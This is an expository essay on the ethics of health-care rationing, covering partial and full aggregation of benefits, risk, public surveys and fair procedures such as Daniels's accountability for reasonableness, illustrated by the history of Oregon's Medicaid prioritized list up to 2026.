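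In a choice between saving a life and twenty arms or saving twenty other arms and 4,000 fingers, canceling the arms against each other first would save the life. But in separate choices, twenty arms outweigh a life, and 4,000 fingers outweigh twenty arms. Canceling therefore makes the two groups that lose separately win when they are combined against the two groups that beat them.

Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, agrees that reversals caused by equal additions would be devastating, but argues that a defender can avoid them by matching each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. Someone who loses an arm can then be told that the service was saving other people's arms, which is a better justification than saving fingers. Hart accepts that two groups that would each lose separately can win together, and thinks no form of partial aggregation can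 prevent this. Hart's explanation is that claims affect one another, much as a football team can beat opponents who are better player for player.

Hart's reply removes the clearest absurdity, but what a service ought to do still depends on how its choices are grouped. In one of Hart's examples, hospital administrators merge wards, which changes who gets treated. Hart can say the merger creates a new choice, because helping one group now commits the hospital to helping the other. That is true, but the patients' needs haven't changed, and they might reasonably ask why the ward plan should determine who gets help.

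### Chains of small steps

Alastair Norcross's article "Comparing Harms" (1997) argues from a death to headaches through a series of slightly lesser harms. The argument needs two premises:

1. However many people suffer one harm in the series, it would be worse if enough people suffered the next, slightly lesser harm.
2. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.

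It follows that enough headaches are worse than a death. If the series had ten steps, for example, and each required ten times as many people, ten billion headaches would be worse than one death. No single step looks objectionable. Losing nine toes is nearly as bad as losing ten, so it would be strange to deny that enough people losing nine toes could be worse than one person losing ten.

A defender who rejects the first premise has to say where the series breaks. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a fixed threshold, which stays the same whatever other claims are in the choice. If it falls between arms and fingers, no number of fingers outweighs one arm, so the chain stops there and Horton's figures no longer produce a cycle. The drawback is that two nearly identical harms on either side of the threshold are treated completely differently, and 4,000 people lose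 their fingers so that one person can keep an arm.

Rejecting the second premise means accepting that outcome A can be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so there may be no ranking from best to worst. The philosopher Larry Temkin takes this possibility seriously, but few others find it easy to accept.

Voorhoeve's rule is about whom to help, so a defender could avoid both denials by accepting Norcross's conclusion that the headaches would be the worse outcome, but holding that the service should save the life anyway. The service would then knowingly choose the worse outcome, which is awkward for an institution meant to improve health.

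The rule still produces a sharp break. Suppose the service can help any one of the groups in the chain, each ten times as large as the one before. Under the rule, the service compares every harm with the death and helps the group with the mildest harm that still counts. It gives no weight to the next group, even though that group's harm is barely milder and it has ten times as many members. Voorhoeve can say that the boundary is vague, but the service needs an exact one to set its budget.

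Norcross accepts that many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones, and argues that most people already live by this view. A lower speed limit would save lives, yet people put up with the extra deaths for the convenience of driving faster.

### Small risks of death

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) bases a second argument on ordinary attitudes to the risks of driving. He argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five of them on average. It is also better for the five million to run this risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

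These two premises are based on different ways of judging risk. The first is based on the outcome, meaning how many people will die. The second is based on each person's prospects beforehand, and many people would run a one-in-a-million risk of death to get rid of a headache.

A defender of partial aggregation who always judges by the outcome will reject the second premise. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five million dies is above 99%, and on this view curing headaches cannot justify a death, however many are cured. But a health service that reasoned this way could not give aspirin to a large enough population. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, Kamm considers it permissible to let people run such risks for small benefits, even when someone is certain to die and nobody will be able to help once the danger to that person has become certain. If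 that person can still be saved at that point, fairness may require saving them rather than curing many headaches.

Judging by prospects allows the aspirin and rejects the first premise, since someone who faces certain death has a far stronger claim than anyone with a one-in-a-million risk. But it has a drawback in prevention. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service can either save one dying patient or vaccinate a million people, which would cut each person's risk of death by five in a million and save five lives on average. If each death means the loss of 40 healthy years, each person's expected gain from the vaccine is about an hour and three-quarters of healthy life. That is too little to count against a death, so the service would save the one patient and let about five other people die.

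Kamm finds the same conflict in spending on AIDS. Prevention may save more lives than treatment. But treatment helps people who will certainly die without it, while prevention slightly reduces the risk for each of many others. Comparing people in pairs by their risk at the time of the decision favors treatment.

Vaccines, screening and blood pressure pills reduce risk, and even surgery only changes a patient's chances. The examples with arms and fingers assume that everyone knows who will lose what, but a planner setting a health budget almost never does. Judging by the outcome doesn't always make the claims for prevention strong enough to count, either. Curran (2025) argues that efforts to help people in the far future give them only extremely weak claims, whether claims are judged beforehand or by the outcome.

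Many people would like to accept small risks of death to prevent headaches, but still refuse to trade a life for headaches. Lazar describes the difficulty of holding both views in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. Each small risk seems worth taking if it prevents enough headaches, and it seems permissible to keep taking such risks, although over enough repetitions somebody will die.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, turns this into an argument against partial aggregation, which Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, reconstructs with three cases, given here with a billion people where Wu has "a zillion":

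1. You can cure one person's headache at a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone else. You should do it.
2. You can cure a billion headaches, but one person chosen at random from a billion others will die. You should not do it.
3. You walk down a corridor with a billion buttons. Each one cures a different person's headache and gives someone else one ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. At the end, whoever holds the winning ticket dies.

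Each button in the corridor seems like the first case, so you should press it. But if you press them all, you cure a billion headaches and someone is certain to die, as in the second case. Horton concludes that only full aggregation is defensible. Someone who judges strictly by prospects could avoid this conclusion by accepting the trade in the second case, where nobody's risk is above one in a billion. That would permit a certain death to cure headaches, as long as nobody knew in advance who would die.

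Wu shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. In the example, saving twenty arms outweighs saving a life, and saving twenty fingers outweighs saving an arm, but saving fingers never outweighs saving a life, however many there are. A rescuer knows that they will face three choices, each between two groups on different islands.

| Day | Saved | Not saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
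| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

Each choice follows the rule, yet the opposite choices would have saved exactly twice as many lives, arms and fingers.

Wu replies that a defender can judge each choice alone or judge the whole plan, but shouldn't try to do both. Similar conflicts arise elsewhere. For example, someone might sensibly accept $10,000 to turn a pain machine up by one barely noticeable step, and still refuse $10 million to turn it up a thousand steps, ending in agony.

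Horton objects both to judging each choice alone and to judging the whole plan. If the rescuer judges each choice alone, the rule requires the three choices in the table but forbids saving the same people all at once on Monday, if that is possible. If the rescuer judges the whole plan, whom to save on Monday may depend on whether a weak heart will last until Tuesday. Wu points out that each objection assumes the other way of judging. This is a fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but both results are still hard to accept.

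A health service has good reason to judge its whole plan rather than each decision separately, since it makes the same kinds of decision every year and can add up their effects. Tomlin also thinks it better to apply the rule about which benefits count to a policy than to each decision, partly because a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be weighed against a death even though a single ailment would not be. The service must then decide how many years of decisions the plan covers, and its choice may affect which patients it treats now.

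### The costs of partial and full aggregation

Full aggregation avoids all four problems. It can rank any number of groups. Adding equal benefits to both options doesn't change their ranking, and splitting a decision into parts doesn't change the total. Full aggregation also treats a small chance of a large benefit as a fraction of that benefit, so it measures prevention and treatment on the same scale.

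The one serious drawback of counting every benefit is that small benefits can outweigh saving a life, and this does not take billions of people. Suppose a day's headache takes away a tenth of that day's health, and saving a life adds 40 healthy years. Curing about 146,000 headaches would then do as much good as saving the life. At two cents a tablet, this would cost roughly $2,900, less than the $4,000 appendectomy on Oregon's list.

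Partial aggregation avoids that result in the simple case, but its verdicts can depend on options nobody chooses, on how administrators group patients, and on how far ahead a planner looks. A fixed threshold removes much of this instability, but it excludes some small benefits even when they compete only with moderate ones, and planners still need a way to judge risk.

Tomlin finds full aggregation's treatment of headaches hard to accept, but says the view is at least coherent and sees no alternative except a better form of partial aggregation. Van Gils believes that even the best version of relevance works only with two groups, and thinks followers of Scanlon should give up the judgment about headaches for a view that can handle any number of groups. This is a strong argument for a health service, which rarely has only two groups to choose between. But Oregon's commissioners applied full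 aggregation, the easiest view to apply to a long list of treatments, in 1990 and then abandoned it.

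## Deciding without an agreed rule: public surveys and fair procedures

A health service has to set its budget even though philosophers haven't agreed on a rule. One option is to ask the public, as the Norwegian health economist Erik Nord proposed at a conference session in Amsterdam in 1993. Daniels had just called for fair procedures, and Nord replied that surveys could show how the public solves the rationing problems and that planners could build the answers into their calculations.

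### The person trade-off

In Nord's method, the person trade-off, respondents judge how many people helped in one way are worth as much as a given number helped in another. An interviewer might describe one program that saves ten people from a fatal illness and another that cures chronic knee pain, then ask how many cures would make the two equally good. Someone who answers 1,000 values saving one life as much as 100 cures.

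Researchers usually value health by asking people about their own lives. With an analog scale, respondents mark a health state on a line between the worst and best possible. With a time trade-off, they say how much of their life they would give up to be healthy, and with a standard gamble, they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Someone who would give up one year in ten to be rid of knee pain values life with it at 0.9. If *u* is that value and everyone would live equally long, cost-effectiveness analysis treats 1/(1 − *u*) cures, or ten in this case, as equal to saving one life.

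So the same person might say 10 by one method and 100 by the other. Daniels thought Nord's question was the right one, because it is directly about choices between patients. With the other methods, researchers infer an answer from what people would accept for themselves.

Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices*, measured the gap between the two kinds of answer in surveys of economics students. The students first valued three health states by one of the usual methods. They then chose which patients to treat, comparing these conditions with each other and with appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal. The researchers based the terms of each choice on the student's valuations, so that a student who followed cost-effectiveness analysis would be indifferent. For example, a student who had valued a condition at 0.9 would be expected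 to consider curing ten people of it as good as saving one person from appendicitis.

The students' choices implied that treating severely ill people was worth ten to 100,000 times as much as their earlier answers predicted. In the example, it would take between 100 and a million cures to match saving one life. All three of the usual methods gave too little weight to saving lives and treating the sickest. Ubel and colleagues thought this partly explained why Oregon's first list, which relied on residents' ratings of health states, failed.

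This study is better evidence than the reaction in Oregon, because bad cost data didn't affect the students' answers. It also counts against Eddy's suggestion that critics had overlooked how many people the cheaper treatment could help, since the students were told the size of each group. But like the Oregon episode, the study doesn't separate resistance to adding up benefits from concern for the worst off. A survey based on Kamm's same-disability case would do that better. Economics students are also an unusual sample, though they may be more comfortable than most people with maximizing a total.

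The students' choices were also inconsistent. A treatment that seemed ten times as beneficial as another in one scenario could seem a hundred times as beneficial in a different one. Ubel and colleagues concluded that person trade-offs would have to give more consistent results before they could replace the established methods.

Some apparently inconsistent answers might reflect a moral view. Suppose someone thinks saving twenty arms is as good as saving a life, and saving 200 fingers is as good as saving an arm. Multiplying gives 4,000 fingers for a life, but a supporter of partial aggregation could accept the first two figures and deny that any number of fingers is enough to match a life. Researchers who assume that the ratios multiply would record this person as confused. Their survey would also have trouble recording the answer "no number", which matters most for Daniels's question.

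### Tastes and reasons

Nord recognized several problems with the method. Answers vary so much that small surveys are unreliable. They also show starting-point bias, in which people first asked whether 1,000 cures would be enough tend to settle on a larger number than people first asked about ten. Nord's remedy was to take people through the arguments before asking for a final answer, which he sometimes did in seminars.

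Daniels suspected that some of the variation was real disagreement. Nord had found that Norwegians' answers differed by political party, and Daniels saw similar divisions when he put such cases to students and health professionals. If so, an average would hide the dispute. If half the public thinks ten cures match a life and the other half thinks 10,000 do, the mean is 5,005, which nobody believes. Using it as the official rate would settle the argument without giving either side a reason to change its mind.

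Daniels's deeper objection was that a survey may record tastes when the decision should rest on reasons. If a group can buy only one flavor of ice cream, a vote between chocolate and vanilla is a sensible way to please the most people. The losers miss out on a flavor they like, whereas people who lose a vote on which patients to treat may have to go along with what they believe is a serious wrong, and learning that most people disagree gives them no reason to change their minds. Using a simple count of preferences to decide whether many small benefits should outweigh a few large ones is also somewhat circular, although Daniels did not put the point that way.

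Daniels still wanted the research, because surveys that took people through the arguments could show which reasons they found persuasive and how deeply they disagreed. Decision-makers could use that information. He also saw cost-effectiveness analysis as one input to a decision, and a US Public Health Service panel that began work in 1993 recommended treating it that way, partly because of his argument. But Daniels worried that planners would still give the analysis too much weight unless they had help with the moral questions.

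### Accountability for reasonableness

Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked out a procedure for American managed care organizations, health plans that decide which new treatments to cover. They called it accountability for reasonableness. Daniels gives four conditions:

1. Publicity: anyone can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
2. Relevance: the reasons rest on evidence and principles that managers, clinicians, patients and the public can all accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
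3. Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the organization can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the organization meets the first three conditions.

The procedure has spread beyond private health plans. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, reports that Britain's National Health Service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have used it as a guide.

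Daniels's case for a fair procedure depends on the reasons it gives the people who lose. A patient whose health plan won't cover a treatment can find out why, and can see that the reason is of a kind they would accept in other cases, though they may still think it received too much weight. The majority has not simply imposed its preferences, because it had to find reasons that the minority also considers relevant. Published decisions build up a record like case law, so patients can check whether the plan treats similar cases alike.

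Badano traces the approach to Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice. A fair procedure, such as a fair lottery, makes its result just when no independent standard identifies the right result. The idea applies to the aggregation problem only if no such standard exists, and Daniels allowed that the problem might have a solution. If it does, a fair procedure could still give the wrong answer, and the losers would have good reason to accept the board's authority without accepting that its decision was right.

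### Applying the conditions to teeth and appendicitis

Suppose a public board has $4,000 left. By the invented figures used earlier for Oregon, it can pay for either one appendectomy, which yields 40 QALYs, or a hundred tooth caps, which together yield 50. Some members want to fund the caps because they produce more health in total. Others want to fund the operation because it saves a life and each dental patient would lose far less.

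The relevance condition admits both reasons, since total health and the severity of a patient's condition both matter when money is short. It excludes reasons such as a donation from a dental supplier or a religious doctrine that many patients don't share. The appeals condition could also change the result. For example, if a surgeon showed that a cap really cost $55, the operation would also produce more health, and both sides would choose it. Oregon's data were so poor in 1990 that an appeals process might have removed many of the strangest rankings.

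If the original figures are correct, though, the board still has two relevant reasons and no rule for weighing them. It could fund the caps while another board with the same facts funded the operation, and both could meet all four conditions. Most boards would probably choose the operation, but that would reflect their members' judgment, because the procedure covers only how to conduct the argument, not how to answer Daniels's original question.

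### Badano's objection

Badano considers this openness a serious flaw. Almost any consideration has some relevance to value for money, so the condition lets in many criteria, including cost-effectiveness, which often takes priority. Badano's main example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service on what to fund and endorses Daniels's approach. In the process Badano describes, NICE considered factors such as severity and innovation only when a treatment was not cost-effective enough to be funded on that basis alone. A body can therefore meet Daniels's conditions while usually favoring the larger total benefit, even though Daniels had rejected that reasoning.

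Badano also objects that only intuition can settle conflicts between the criteria. People can't fully explain their intuitions to others, so habit or outside pressure may determine the result without anyone noticing. In 2005, local British health authorities came under intense pressure to fund the drug Herceptin for early-stage breast cancer before it was licensed for that use or NICE had assessed its value for money. Newspapers and patient groups campaigned for it. One authority that had refused to fund it changed its decision after the health secretary met its staff.

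The episode shows how strong the pressure can be, but it is weaker evidence against Daniels's procedure. Badano accepts that publicity and appeals would have helped, since no official would openly say they funded a drug to please a minister. But an official who gives in to pressure can still describe the result as a careful balance of severity against cost, and nobody can show that it isn't.

Badano suggests "full acceptability" as a possible replacement for relevance. Decision-makers would look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Reasonable people, in this sense, want decisions that others like them can accept too. Since somebody always loses, the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed choosing the arrangement that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. That requires comparing people's objections in pairs. The patient with appendicitis has a stronger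 objection to dying than any dental patient has to going without a cap, so the board should pay for the operation.

This gives the board a definite answer, but only because the procedure includes a contested answer to the aggregation problem. Badano also leaves room for Voorhoeve's rule, and under that rule's tentative threshold, enough caps would outweigh the operation. The board would have to choose between that rule and strict pairwise comparison before using full acceptability. Badano offers full acceptability as a direction for research and does not claim to have worked out these details.

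### Oregon's list after 1990

Oregon has left the matter to a public commission for more than thirty years. The commission replaced its first formula with broad categories, under which it moved many treatments by hand. In 2008 it began using a new scoring method, described in the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). Each condition-treatment pair, or line, goes into one of nine weighted categories.

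| Category | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity and newborn care | 100 | Prenatal care |
| Prevention and early detection | 95 | Immunizations, routine dental exams |
| Chronic disease management | 75 | Drugs for diabetes |
| Reproductive services | 70 | Contraception |
| Comfort care | 65 | Hospice care |
| Fatal conditions | 40 | Appendectomy |
| Nonfatal conditions | 20 | Treatment of closed fractures |
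| Conditions that resolve on their own | 5 | Treatment of diaper rash |
| Inconsequential care | 1 | Treatment of viral warts |

The commission then calculates

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need.

Total impact combines the benefit to the patient's healthy life (0 to 10) with the suffering the condition causes, its effects on other people and the vulnerability of the population affected (0 to 5 each). For fatal and nonfatal conditions, it also includes up to 5 points for preventing complications. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 5, and need, which measures how often the condition requires medical services, runs from 0 to 1. Cost only breaks ties. Schizophrenia scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600, while a minor sprain scores 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

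With invented scores, an appendectomy might get 40 × 17 × 5 × 1 = 3,400. A tooth cap, if it counts as treatment for a nonfatal condition, might get 20 × 8 × 4 × 1 = 640. The cap's score would stay the same if its price fell to a cent, because the formula does not include how many caps the price of an operation could buy. It ranks treatments mainly by how much they matter to each patient, so it resembles the one-to-one comparison that Eddy thought explained the outcry in 1990.

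Small benefits to many people still count heavily when they come from prevention. The commission wanted to keep the population healthy rather than wait for people to get sick, so it gave prevention a large advantage in the category weights. A screening test with a total impact of 9 and an effectiveness of 4 would score 95 × 9 × 4 × 1 = 3,420, just above the appendectomy. Cheap cures for minor conditions lost the advantage they had under the old formula.

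The commission moved fewer than 5% of lines by hand under this method, compared with over 70% under the previous one. On a list of today's length, that is about 30 lines instead of 450. The change partly answers Badano's worry about hidden intuition, since anyone can read the weights and challenge them. But the commission still had to choose the weights, and there is no agreed principle for giving a fatal condition a weight of 40 and a nonfatal one 20. The low rate of hand adjustment shows that the formula usually matches the commissioners' judgment, but it doesn't show that their judgment is right.

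In other respects the commission comes fairly close to meeting Daniels's conditions. The Health Evidence Review Commission, which replaced it in 2011, has thirteen volunteer members, including five physicians and two consumer advocates. It reviews evidence in public meetings and publishes the list, and patients can appeal when the program refuses a treatment.

### The end of coverage by rank

In 2026 the list had 641 lines, and the state funded 470 of them, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026). Oregon needs a federal waiver to let a treatment's rank decide whether Medicaid covers it. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid first granted the waiver in 1994, but when it renewed the waiver in 2022, it required the state to end the practice by January 1, 2027.

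Rank had already lost much of its use as a way to control spending. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Frequently Asked Questions*, the funding line has not moved since 2012 because federal officials stopped allowing moves that would reduce benefits. In *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups*, Oregon's Medicaid director, Sandoe (2025), told federal officials that many treatments below the line would count as medically unnecessary in other states, and that only a limited number of necessary services, such as acupuncture for tension headaches, went uncovered for budget reasons. The program could also make exceptions. It normally refused allergy shots for hay fever, for example, but could pay for them if they would improve a patient's asthma.

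Federal officials replied in January 2026 that Oregon could keep using the list to guide decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs a treatment and whether evidence supports it, but that the state's formal Medicaid plan would have to define what the program covers. A bill to bring state law into line failed in the 2026 legislative session, but the Oregon Health Authority (2026) had already told legislators that it would make the required changes anyway.

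The state planned to submit amendments to its Medicaid plan by October 1, which would give federal officials 90 days to review them. Neither the state nor the federal government appears to have announced an approval by early December. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*, nobody will lose benefits because of the change, and the program will begin to cover necessary treatment for conditions such as tension headaches and fibromyalgia. The state estimated in April that the change would raise its payments to regional health plans by 0.7%.

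The federal decision enforces ordinary Medicaid rules and does not address whether small benefits to many people should outweigh large benefits to a few, but it changes where Oregon makes such choices. A treatment passes a test of medical necessity if it would help the patient, regardless of what else the money could do. Treatments for headaches and cancer can both pass, so nobody has to rank them.

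Oregon's Medicaid money is still limited. Oregon Health Authority's *New Federal Rules and Upcoming Changes to the Oregon Health Plan* (2026) estimates that the state will lose about $12 billion in federal funding over ten years. In July, KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026) reported that the options for cuts included fewer benefits and limits on treatments. By November, state officials were planning to scale back special programs for children and young adults with disabilities (Dawson, *Facing cuts, Oregon could limit special Medicaid programs*, 2026).

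Daniels had described how this kind of decision can hide the aggregation problem. Clopidogrel, a blood thinner, cost far more than aspirin and was about 8% better at preventing heart attacks in high-risk patients. A health plan might refuse to pay for it because the money could do more good elsewhere. If the plan never says where, nobody can tell which patients' benefits it put first. Oregon will face the same difficulty if it pays for headache treatment while cutting services for disabled children. The ranked list had many faults, but it let people see which treatments the state had put ahead of others.
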